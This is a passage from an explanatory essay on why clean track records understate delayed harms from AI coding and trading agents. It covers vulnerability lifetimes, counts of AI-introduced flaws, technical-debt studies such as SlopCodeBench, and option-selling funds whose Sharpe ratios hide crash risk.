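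Two studies give little reason to expect dangerous kinds of flaw to surface sooner than the rest. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that some kinds lasted longer than others when they pooled all projects, but the differences were not significant within Chromium, Firefox or Linux. The pooled differences seem to arise because flaws last longer in some projects, which also have more flaws of certain kinds. Iannone and colleagues report that developers fixed flaws in input checking sooner than flaws in memory handling, but they compared across projects and suspect that the Linux kernel strongly influenced the memory result.

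Iannone and colleagues studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found shorter lifetimes, with a median of 511 days and a mean of 948. One reason is that they counted from the last commit that contributed to a flaw, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues defined the start as the first. The later start may be fairer for judging a review, because there was no complete flaw to find before then. If the lag were exponentially distributed with a mean of 948 days, the bound for the company's record would be 3.3%. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports similar average lifespans, between 847 and 1,473 days for different collections of software packages.

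All of these averages cover only flaws that somebody found and published. They are too short because they leave out flaws that somebody will find later, in 2030 for example. They also leave out flaws that nobody will ever find, but this matters little because those flaws hurt nobody. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the mean lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. They think this is probably because projects keep adding flaws at much the same rate while their code gets older. Right truncation, the bias toward quick harms described in the last section, would also produce such a rise.

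The four-year estimate is also biased upward, because it leaves out the many bugs that developers fix before the next release without anyone giving them a CVE number, and those are presumably among the quickest to be fixed. One automatic testing tool has led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, most of which never received a number. Four years is therefore a reasonable baseline for published flaws in established, human-written software, but it could be wrong by a factor of two for a particular company.

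### What the count of AI-written flaws can show so far

The most direct evidence on AI-written code comes from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities that the lab traces to AI coding tools. The researchers collect published security advisories, find the commit that fixed each flaw, and use git blame to find the commits that introduced it. They then check whether any of those commits carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model examines the fix to identify the flaw and judges whether the signed commit caused it. The lab warns that this lightweight model may misjudge borderline cases.

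The list has 78 vulnerabilities for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, and 43 of them are rated critical or high. The researchers went through 46,831 advisories but could try to trace only the 24% that came with a fix, about 11,000.

The true number is higher, because some tools leave no signature and some developers delete it. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that he expects five to ten times as many cases, or roughly 400 to 700. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which relies heavily on AI-written code and has over 300 advisories, of which the lab could confirm only about 20 as cases. His estimate is a rough guess extrapolated from a few projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that any single method of recognising agents' commits can greatly undercount them.

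Dividing the 78 by the number of advisories also doesn't show that AI causes under 1% of vulnerabilities. Zhao made this point in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, where he called the count, then 74, a lower bound. The lab doesn't know who or what wrote the code behind the remaining advisories.

Zhao's estimate corrects for published flaws that nobody could attribute to an AI tool, but not for undiscovered flaws, which are the larger gap when harms are slow to appear. The oldest code that agents committed during the period was less than eleven months old at the end of it. If agents committed code at a steady rate, and the time flaws take to surface is exponentially distributed with a mean of four years, only about 10% of the flaws would have surfaced by March 2026. The 78 known flaws would then imply a total of about 750, before any correction for missing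 signatures. With a mean of two years, the total would be about 400. Since agents were probably writing more code each month, both totals are more likely too low than too high.

People found some of the flaws on the list very quickly. One affects versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 of OpenClaw, and if those numbers are dates, somebody found and published it within about a month. But the list is so new that it can only include flaws that were found quickly.

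The count is also rising steeply. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026) gives about 18 cases for seven months of 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. The monthly figures for January, February and March were 6, 15 and 35. There are several possible reasons, and the count alone can't separate them:

- Agents are writing more code. Zhao said that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub, and that the share was still growing.
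- The lab is getting better at tracing. It is still improving its checks and adding databases.
- The code is getting older, so more of its flaws have had time to surface.
- People are looking harder at particular projects. Five of the ten recent vulnerabilities shown on the dashboard are in OpenClaw.

We can estimate how much of the increase comes from ageing. If agents had written the same amount of code every month since May 2025, the total code in which a flaw could surface would have grown by just under a quarter between January and March. The count grew almost sixfold, so ageing explains only a small part of the increase.

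The number of published vulnerabilities was also growing well before this. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds that monthly publications have increased since 2017, with faster growth from October 2022. AI systems that search for old flaws may add to the numbers. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports that one such effort, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published entries.

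So the rise doesn't show that agents' code is getting worse. The census even has some evidence in agents' favour, because bug fixes followed AI commits less often than chance would predict. But this measure, too, counts only bugs somebody has already noticed. Researchers who don't want to wait for bugs to be noticed can instead track warnings from automatic checkers, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does for AI-signed commits in over 6,000 repositories.

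### What kinds of flaw recent agents leave

Another way to avoid the wait is to have agents build software and then search it thoroughly for flaws. The security company Theori did this in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a July 2026 study that used Xint, a scanner Theori sells. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications from scratch. The study also included a large, mature web application that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Of the flaws Xint reported, 434 remained after checking.

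Resource exhaustion was the largest group, at 21%. For example, an application might let anyone request a list of unlimited length, so a few large requests can bring the server down. Authorisation flaws, such as the one in change 212, made up another 20%. Of the 23 critical flaws in the small applications, 11 were exposed secrets, such as a default key that lets an attacker forge a login.

Judging from the study's chart, injection flaws, where an attacker sneaks commands into a form field, made up 3 of 196 findings in the small applications and 41 of 238 in the large one. Theori had expected many and reports that they barely appeared, but that is true only of the small applications. Authorisation flaws also rose from 11% of findings in the small applications to 28% in the large one. Since there was only one large application, these differences could be due to that particular program. Still,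 it makes sense that a permission rule is harder to apply consistently across hundreds of pages than across five.

The study also has no comparison with human-written applications, so it can't show whether agents do better or worse than people. One page says Theori proved all 434 findings exploitable, but another says nobody ran them as live exploits. Theori also benefits commercially if readers worry about AI-written code. I would trust the mix of flaws more than the total, although the mix includes only flaws the scanner can recognise.

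Theori scanned each application once, so the study has no data on how long these flaws would have stayed hidden. The kinds of flaw give some indication:

| Kind of flaw | What brings it to light | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Growth in traffic or data, or a deliberate attack | Long while the product is small, then short, because everyone notices when the server fails |
| Exposed secret | A search of the code, or an attacker who guesses the default key | Short if somebody runs a search, otherwise open-ended, because a forged login looks like a real one |
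| Missing authorisation check | Somebody who requests a record that isn't theirs | Probably long, especially on pages that few people use |

Resource exhaustion complicates the calculation of M because its chance of surfacing starts near zero and rises as the product grows. The 74% bound from the last section applies to lags with this pattern.

Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, explained the pattern in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. He said models have learned to avoid well-documented flaws that are visible in a single line, but still struggle with problems that require understanding the whole system, such as how many requests it should handle. An engineer who reads one change at a time has the same difficulty. If agents now avoid mainly the flaws that are easy to spot, early results will improve faster than the code's long-term security.

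### When one model repeats the same flaw

The bound of 3/M assumes that harms surface independently. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for their data, although they note that a new testing tool or a newly discovered class of flaw can lead to many discoveries at once. Their data came from 11 separate projects with many contributors, whereas an agent's record comes from one model, which tends to repeat the same mistake on similar tasks.

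Several studies have found that models repeat the same security flaws. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received identical requests for small automation tools. Every program for sending email had the same kind of injection flaw, and every program for watching folders could be made to open files elsewhere on the computer. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model also has its own pattern of weaknesses, which recurs across different types of application. For some models, a visible feature of a website was a good predictor of a hidden flaw behind it.

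Flaws also occur together. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (Zhu, 2026) used a language model to judge 3,700 pieces of code from five open models. Of the pieces with both a cross-site scripting flaw (which lets an attacker run scripts in another user's browser) and weak encryption, 82.5% also contained a hard-coded password or key, about three times the overall rate.

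The evidence from real projects is weaker. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, and say that AI-introduced defects last longer where review is shallow. But they had to use a detector to guess which code was AI-written, and it was right only 72% of the time in tests. Those results imply that it would label about 29% of human-written files as AI-written, so some of the "AI" templates may come from people copying the same example.

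A clean record is weaker evidence of security when the AI repeats the same mistake. Suppose that 50 of the company's 1,000 changes are flawed. If the flaws surface independently, with a mean lag of four years, the chance of six months without a discovery is about 5%. Now suppose that all 50 contain the same mistake, and that nobody recognises any of them until somebody discovers the pattern, which also takes four years on average. The chance of a clean six months is then e^(−0.5/4), or 88%. The manager would see the same clean record in both cases, but in the second it would be hardly any evidence that the code is secure, and a single discovery would show that 50 changes previously judged good are flawed.

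Adding the records of other companies that use the same model doesn't solve this, because their code may contain the same undiscovered mistake. But when thousands of projects share a flaw, there are more chances for somebody to find it, and every owner can then search for it. Zhao points out that attackers who know the pattern can also scan thousands of repositories for it.

Owners may not have long to react. According to The Decoder, of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, half had a confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, and about 23% had one on or before the day of disclosure. But only around 1.3% of published vulnerabilities have a confirmed attack. The share of changes that lead to a break-in should therefore be much lower than the share that are flawed, so a bound on flawed changes is not a bound on break-ins.

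### The six-month record with lags of two and seven years

The table in the last section gave a bound of 2.6% for a mean lag of two years, roughly Chromium's. With a mean lag of seven years, roughly OpenSSL's, M is about 35 and the bound rises to 8.6%. So the same clean record is compatible with up to 26 flawed changes per 1,000 if the mean lag is two years, and up to 86 if it is seven.

The 8.6% is probably too low even if seven years is right. If the lag were exponential, the median would be about 31% shorter than the mean, but the median lifetime of OpenSSL's flaws is nearly as long as the mean. This suggests fewer of them were found early than the formula implies.

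The company's product is too new for its own history to show which lag to use. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention better security procedures as one possible reason why flaw lifetimes differ between projects. A company that regularly has outside testers attack its product may therefore have grounds for assuming two years, but one that mostly waits for complaints should use the longer lag.

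## Technical debt in code that works

An investigator can trace a security flaw to one change or a few, but no single change is to blame for technical debt such as the 150 copies of the discount rule, each of which appears in the track record as a success.

### How small delays add up

Suppose a careful change takes two hours, and the agent can save 20 minutes with a shortcut that makes every later change six seconds slower. (These numbers are invented.) A reviewer who weighs 20 minutes against six seconds will accept the shortcut, which is reasonable for that one change.

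If the agent does this every time, the first change takes 100 minutes and each later one takes 0.1 minutes longer than the one before. By the 200th change, the work takes two hours again, so the shortcuts no longer save any time. The 1,000th change takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. After n changes, the company's total loss is roughly

time lost − time saved = 0.05n² − 20n minutes

The shortcuts save the company time overall for the first 400 changes, or about ten weeks at its pace. By the 1,000th change, they have added about 500 more hours of work than they saved. A two-month trial would have shown a net saving.

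Real technical debt grows less evenly. Some shortcuts are in code that nobody touches again and cause no delay, while others make each other worse. But whenever each shortcut slows all later work, the time saved grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the time lost grows with the square of that number.

The bound of 3/M doesn't help here because it limits the share of changes that are harmful. In this example, no single change does enough harm for anyone to count it, so the company could still have a clean record after ten years.

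In one respect, though, technical debt is easier to deal with than a hidden security flaw, because it builds up with the number of changes. An agent that works ten times as fast reaches its 1,000th change in a tenth of the time, so the owner may see the effect within months if somebody measures the right thing.

### Static-analysis warnings as a measure of debt

Researchers can't measure technical debt directly, so they usually count signs of it. Static-analysis tools scan a program's text without running it and flag patterns that tend to make code harder to maintain, which programmers call "code smells". For example, a program may catch every possible error and carry on, so that when a file fails to load, nobody learns why. These warnings are easy to count on the day the code is merged, but a smell slows people down only if they have to work on that code again.

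He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used such counts to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can save standing instructions for Cursor in a file, and the researchers dated adoption from the first commit that touched such a file. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor by March 2025 and matched them, by age and activity in earlier months, with 1,380 that had not.

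They then compared how the two groups changed over time. If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 115 in the matched ones, the estimated effect of adoption is 150/115, an increase of about 30%. This method removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them, but not the effect of, say, a new developer who introduces Cursor and also tends to rush.

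The gain in speed was large but brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and the researchers found no significant gain after that. The signs of debt lasted longer. On average after adoption, there were 30.3% more warnings, and complexity, a score for how hard the program's logic is to follow, was 41.6% higher. (The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as about 25%, which conflicts with its results table.) The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

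Warnings and complexity are both totals for the whole project, so they grow with it. Once He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell to about 9%. Cursor seems to have added warnings mainly by adding code. Somebody still has to maintain that code, but the added warnings don't show that it was worse line for line.

Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and the researchers couldn't see how much anyone used Cursor after creating the file. Some matched projects probably used other AI tools. The rise in warnings and complexity was larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instructions also made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused the rise.

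*Debt Behind the AI Boom* measures technical debt in 302,600 commits, each signed by one of five AI tools. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the code just before and just after each commit. They found that 9.1% of the commits introduced issues the checkers could detect. Those commits introduced 484,366 issues in total, 89% of which were code smells. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

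About half of the commits were less than three months old, so it is natural to expect the surviving share to fall as developers get round to cleaning up. The figures by age give little sign of that:

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Share still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

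The table suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the oldest group would have far fewer left than the youngest. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups come from different periods and probably different mixes of tools and projects.

The 22.7% may also be too low for a company that counts only merged changes. The researchers scanned commits on all branches, including unmerged work, so some of the issues that disappeared were probably in code that developers fixed before merging or never merged. They also counted an issue as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the automatic decision on whether an issue had survived was right in about 85% of cases, and about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms.

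The study also found that AI commits removed about 7,000 more code smells than they introduced (439,817 versus 432,748). Part of this difference may come from the counting rules, since the study counted an issue as introduced only if it was on a line the commit had changed, but as removed wherever it disappeared. Even so, the near balance is evidence against the idea that AI tools simply fill projects with smells. But the commits introduced about 1.5 security warnings for each one they removed.

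The researchers had no reliable set of human-only commits for comparison, so the study can't show whether people would have left fewer issues. The checkers also can't detect missing tests, outdated documentation or poor overall design, such as a discount rule that is tidily written but repeated in 150 places.

### What happens when agents build on their own code

Most tests of coding agents set a task, check the answer and start again with fresh code, so technical debt cannot affect the results. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) instead had agents extend the same program several times. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation.

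In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code files. The first stage covers files in one programming language, the second adds two more, and the fifth adds another three. An agent that hard-codes the first language throughout its program will pass the first stage but have to rework much of its code later. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent is responsible for the design.

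The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) They first give each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

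Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. In one problem, the main function written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines and 13 paths to 240 lines and 92 paths over eight stages. Its weight rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The final version repeats the same two steps in full for each of seven settings, much like the copied discount rule.

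Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers sampled the histories of 473 Python projects maintained by people. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects that had enough data to compare their first and last versions. The average erosion score was 0.68 for the agents' code and 0.34 for the latest versions of the human projects.

The comparison favours the human projects in some ways. They were still being maintained when the researchers sampled them, so projects abandoned because of their debt were less likely to be included. They are also mostly larger and older than a program with eight stages, and a single change affects a large program's score less. The 77% figure is more informative than the gap in averages because it compares each program with its own earlier version.

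Much of the agents' code didn't fully work, which is a bigger limitation for the company. The best model passed every test at only 14.8% of stages, and no model completed any problem without a failure. A reviewer would have sent much of this code back. The basic instruction also told agents that they only needed to satisfy the specification, so they had no reason to tidy up.

Orlanski and colleagues tried prompting agents to write better code. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model. Quality started out better, but in most cases it still declined from one stage to the next. With this prompt and another that asked for a plan first, the cost per stage rose by about 12% on average, and the agents passed slightly fewer stages in full. Standing instructions to write clean code are probably worth having, but on this evidence they don't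 replace someone reviewing the whole program from time to time.

### Whether the debt slows later work

Warnings and erosion matter to the owner only if they make later changes slower or more error-prone. The evidence that they do is weaker than the evidence that they accumulate.

He et al. tested whether developers added less code in the month after a project became more complex. Their estimate is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added the next month by 2^(−0.718), or 0.61, a drop of 39%. (They report 64.5%, apparently because 2^0.718 is 1.645.) The same calculation gives a 33% drop when warnings double, where they report 50.3%.

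By the estimate, the 41.6% rise in complexity that followed Cursor's adoption would reduce lines added by about 22%. That would be a serious loss, but lines added are a crude measure of progress. A developer who spends a month replacing 150 copies of a rule with a single copy does useful work but adds very few lines.

Debt also doesn't explain most of the loss of speed after two months. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's instructions, the gain in speed persisted. The return to normal speed is therefore poor evidence of debt.

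In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of running the model for one stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. Erosion was only weakly correlated with the cost of the next stage, at 0.17, while the number of lines had a correlation of 0.50. A large program costs more to change even if it is well built, and the later specifications may also have been harder. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next stage passed.

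Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, an experiment reported in *Echoes of AI*, and published their plan before collecting the data. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small recipe-finding web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI. In total, 151 people completed one of the two phases, and 95% of them were professional developers.

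The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting code. They saw no consistent warning signs that AI-assisted code was harder to maintain.

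This is reassuring about large effects, but the experiment was too small to rule out smaller ones. Only 75 people completed the second phase, out of a planned 128. That gave the experiment a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times were also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of these later estimated their own working time. The data can't rule out a slowdown of 38 minutes, which would be 22% of the median time for code written without AI. The Cursor data also imply a figure of 22%, but the two figures measure different things.

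### How these results can all hold

The four studies look at different amounts of work under different kinds of supervision:

| Study | How much change to the same code | Who steered the AI | Evidence of debt | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Months of ordinary development | Open-source developers, to an unknown degree | Warnings, complexity, lines added | Cursor, mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
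| *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | Single commits, followed to the latest version | Unknown | Warnings | Five tools, up to early 2026 |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Three to eight stages | Nobody | Erosion, verbosity, cost of the next stage | 15 models, up to GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Borg and colleagues | One feature and one later change | A developer at the keyboard | Time and quality of the next change | Assistants from late 2024 |

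In the invented example, one shortcut slows the next change by six seconds. An experiment with one AI-assisted feature and one later change could not detect this, because its estimate is uncertain by more than half an hour in either direction. Repeating the shortcut 1,000 times doubles the time a change takes. A null result after one round is therefore compatible with a clear decline over many rounds.

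Borg and colleagues also gave everyone the same feature to build. This makes the comparison of code quality fair, but it limits how much extra code people could produce, which seems to be the main way Cursor added warnings. Even so, one participant who pushed the AI as far as possible added 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large style library. This solution had the second-highest quality score in the first phase because the score is an average over files, and good extra files raise it. A high score is therefore little indication of how much code the next developer has to deal with.

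The choice of measure explains another apparent conflict. AI commits removed about as many code smells as they introduced, yet the structure of agents' programs in SlopCodeBench steadily worsened. Within SlopCodeBench, duplication nearly doubled over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. Agents seem able to keep individual lines tidy while copying whole blocks and enlarging functions that are already too big. A company that tracks only simple warnings could miss this decline.

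Supervision may also matter a great deal. In the experiment with no detectable harm, a developer worked alongside the AI, whereas nobody read the code in the benchmark with the clearest decline. In 321 of the human-run projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined, the typical erosion score rose by 0.014 after January 2024, when AI tools were spreading, compared with 0.026 per stage for the unsupervised agents. These comparisons don't establish that human review keeps debt down, because none of the four studies varied the amount of review while keeping everything else the same, and nobody knows how much AI-written code the 321 projects contain.

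These numbers are all hard to apply to current agents because the tools studied are older. The late-2024 assistants mostly completed or suggested code, while today's agents can write whole features. Newer models don't always produce cleaner structure. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 had the lowest average erosion, at 0.49, but the average for Anthropic's Opus models rose from 0.70 for version 4.5 to 0.76 for version 4.7.

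The company's technical debt is likely to grow if the agent adds a lot of code over many rounds and nobody looks after the overall design. How much the debt will slow the company's work is uncertain, and the company will have to measure that itself.

### Recording the time and defects of the next change

The usual records don't show whether working code carries technical debt. He and colleagues cite a study of 567 proposed changes written by Claude Code, of which project maintainers merged 83.8%. That figure reflects the maintainers' judgment when they reviewed the changes. Revert rates, which measure how often developers undo merged changes, cover only a slightly longer period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study of 802 developers, reports flat revert rates.

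Developers revert a change when it breaks something and they can identify it as the cause. The 83rd copy of a discount rule works, so nobody reverts it, and once other changes depend on it, removing it may break more than it repairs. A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a wave of obvious failures, but we would expect the same rate whether or not debt was building up.

The company could instead track later changes to the same code. For each one, it would record the files changed, the hours people spent, the cost of the agent's runs, the number of attempts, and whether a defect came to light within a fixed period such as 30 days. The fixed period keeps old and new changes comparable. The hours should include reading and reviewing, since much of the harm from bad structure is the time people need to understand it.

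The company records the time and defects against the part of the code involved, not against any earlier action, so nobody has to decide which of 150 copies was to blame. If work on the billing code takes longer every month and work on the login page doesn't, the company knows to examine the billing code, even though every change to both was a success.

In the invented example, this measure would give a fairly early warning. Suppose the time per change varies with a standard deviation of 100 minutes because some tasks are bigger than others. A common rule of thumb is that a comparison needs about 16/d² cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. (For a medium effect of 0.5, this gives 64 people per group, or the total of 128 that Borg and colleagues had planned for.) With 100 changes in each group, the company could detect a 40-minute difference.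 The gap between the first 100 changes and the latest 100 reaches that size after 500 changes, or about three months. By then, the shortcuts have added roughly 40 more hours of work than they saved, compared with 500 hours three months later.

In a real company, tasks may get harder as the product matures, which would look like debt. The company could correct for this by dividing the actual time by an estimate made beforehand, but the estimate should come from someone who sees only the task description. Engineers who know that the billing code is slow to change will raise their estimates, which keeps the ratio flat and hides the debt. Alternatively, the company could compare similar tasks, such as adding a new type of discount.

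The agent may also improve while the code gets worse. A new model that works twice as fast can hide a code base that has become twice as hard to change. The company can separate the two effects by keeping a copy of the code from six months ago and having the same agent do the same small task several times on each version. If the task takes 30% longer on the current version, the difference comes from the code, though some of it may reflect the product's size rather than poor structure. These trial runs are cheap, but they leave out the time an engineer needs to understand the result, so engineers should occasionally do the task themselves, with a different engineer on each version.

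Warnings, duplication and the size of the largest functions are still useful alongside these records because they are available as soon as the agent finishes a change. They are best used to choose which code to examine first. If warnings rise in the billing code but the next ten changes there are as quick and free of defects as before, the company has little reason to spend a week cleaning it up. But if those ten changes take twice as long, flat warnings and the agent's record of accepted changes are not good reasons to leave the code as it is.

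## Financial positions that gain steadily before a large loss

A financial position can gain at the same pace every month until a single loss exceeds everything it has earned. There may be no warning of that loss, whereas technical debt gives some warning because each change takes a little longer than the last.

### How a losing strategy can look good for two years

Suppose the company also has an agent that invests its spare cash, with the same stake every month. In 99 months out of 100 the agent gains 1% of the stake, and in the other month it loses the whole stake. Its average result is

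0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01% a month

So the strategy loses a little money in the long run, but the chance of 24 straight months of gains is 0.99^24, or 79%. The chance is 55% for five years and 30% for ten. An owner who looks at the agent's first two years will therefore usually find a total gain of 24% of the stake and no losing month.

This harm is delayed, so a closer look at each month's accounts would find nothing wrong. Waiting for old trades to mature doesn't help either if every bet ends within the month, because last year's trades can no longer do any harm. Each month then counts in full, but the record contains only 24 of them. By the rule of three, the chance of a crash could still be as high as 3/24, or 12.5% a month, while the strategy breaks even at a chance of just under 1%. The owner would need about 300 months, or 25 years, without a crash to show that the chance is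 below that level. An agent that makes 1,000 trades a month doesn't shorten the wait, because one crash hits all the trades together.

### A hypothetical fund that sold crash insurance

Traders can build a position like this by selling put options. The buyer of a put option pays the seller a fee for protection against the market falling below a fixed level, called the strike. If the market is below the strike when the option expires, the seller pays the difference. Otherwise the seller keeps the fee and owes nothing.

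Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, described an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how little a good record can reveal about risk. All it did was sell put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The options lasted three months at most, and their strikes were about 7% below the index. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2007), in *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, give the results that this strategy would have produced at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

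| | Imaginary fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Best month | 27.0% | 14.0% |

The economist James Hamilton wrote on his blog, Econbrowser, that a $100 million investment would have grown to $2.7 billion in the fund, compared with $367 million in the index.

The fund's first trade shows how it made this money. On 20 December 1991, when the index stood at 387, the fund sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360, which protected buyers against a fall below that level, for about $1.06 million. By 17 January the index had risen to 419 and the contracts were worth less than a quarter of their sale price, so the fund had gained $805,000, or 8.1% of its $10 million in capital.

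The fund survived the crisis of August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and many real hedge funds suffered catastrophic losses. Those were its two worst months, but October and November were its two best, and it ended the year up 87.3%. Hamilton argues that if the fund had carried on for long enough, the market would eventually have fallen far enough to wipe out its capital, but an investor who saw it recover in 1998 could easily have concluded that the strategy could withstand a crisis.

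A business that gains steadily from selling insurance can be sound. *Option Strategies* cites a study in which selling pairs of index options, which cost the seller money if the index moves far in either direction, returned an average of 3.15% a week. Chan and colleagues point out that reinsurers cover catastrophes for a living, but that reinsurers know how large the losses can be and hold reserves to match. Someone who sees only a fund's monthly returns can't tell whether it is run this way or will fail in the next crash.

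### Why the Sharpe ratio favours such positions

Investors often compare track records by the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of the excess returns

The excess return is the return above what a safe investment would have paid, and the standard deviation measures how much that excess return has varied. Analysts usually multiply a monthly ratio by √12 to annualize it. Lo's fund had an annual ratio of 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the S&P 500.

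The ratio measures risk by how much past returns vary, so it cannot reflect a loss that has not happened yet. If the company's agent gains exactly 1% in each of its first 24 months, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio if the manager has no ability to predict the market. They divided the future into possible states, such as a crash or a calm year. Each state has a true probability p and a price q, which is what the market charges today for one dollar paid in that state. (They scale the prices so that they add up to 1.) They then looked for the portfolio with the least variation for a given average excess return. The answer is

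excess return in a state = average + c × (1 − q/p)

where c is a positive constant. People dislike losing money in a crash and will pay a lot for protection, so q may be 3% for a crash with a true probability of 1%. The bracket is then −2, and the portfolio has a heavy loss in that state. In states where protection is cheap for its probability, the portfolio earns more than its average. The formula has no term for skill, since a manager needs only to sell protection where it is expensive.

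A manager can approximate this portfolio by holding the index and selling two kinds of option, one that pays the buyer after a large fall and one that pays after a large rise. Selling the second kind gives up the manager's largest gains, which improves the ratio because unusually large gains also count as variation.

In one example from Goetzmann and colleagues, the index alone has an annual ratio of 0.631. Selling the two options raises it to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. This is a modest improvement of 18% that requires no skill. With returns measured monthly, the largest possible improvement in the same market is only 1.4%. These long-run ratios reflect crashes as often as they really occur. A record of a few years may include the fees from selling options but no crash, and they warn that its ratio can then be extraordinarily high. Most of the danger for an owner therefore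 comes from the record being short.

One example is Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of having the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Its manager had said that it could earn 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. Part of the fund's success seems to have come from selling put options. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

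An agent could end up in such a position without any attempt to deceive. A developer who tries many versions of a trading agent and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio may well be selecting for hidden crash risk. Goetzmann and colleagues also found that after a run of losses, a manager can raise the expected ratio for the whole evaluation period by borrowing heavily for the rest of it. An owner who judges an agent by that ratio may therefore be rewarding it for taking more risk when it is doing badly.

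### The minimum length of a track record

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, derived how long a record must be before its Sharpe ratio means much. Their formula gives the number of returns needed to show that the true ratio is above a chosen threshold:

n = 1 + [1 − γ₃S + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × S²] × (z / (S − S*))²

The terms are:

- S is the observed Sharpe ratio for one period, so for monthly returns it is the monthly ratio.
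- S* is the threshold, for the same period.
- z depends on the required confidence and is 1.645 for 95%.
- γ₃ is the skewness of the returns. It is zero if gains and losses are symmetrical, and negative if the extreme results are mostly losses.
- γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is higher if extreme results are common. For a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, it is 3.

The last factor sets the basic length, and it quadruples if the gap between the observed ratio and the threshold halves. The square bracket increases the length if the returns have negative skewness or "fat tails", meaning more extreme results than the bell curve predicts.

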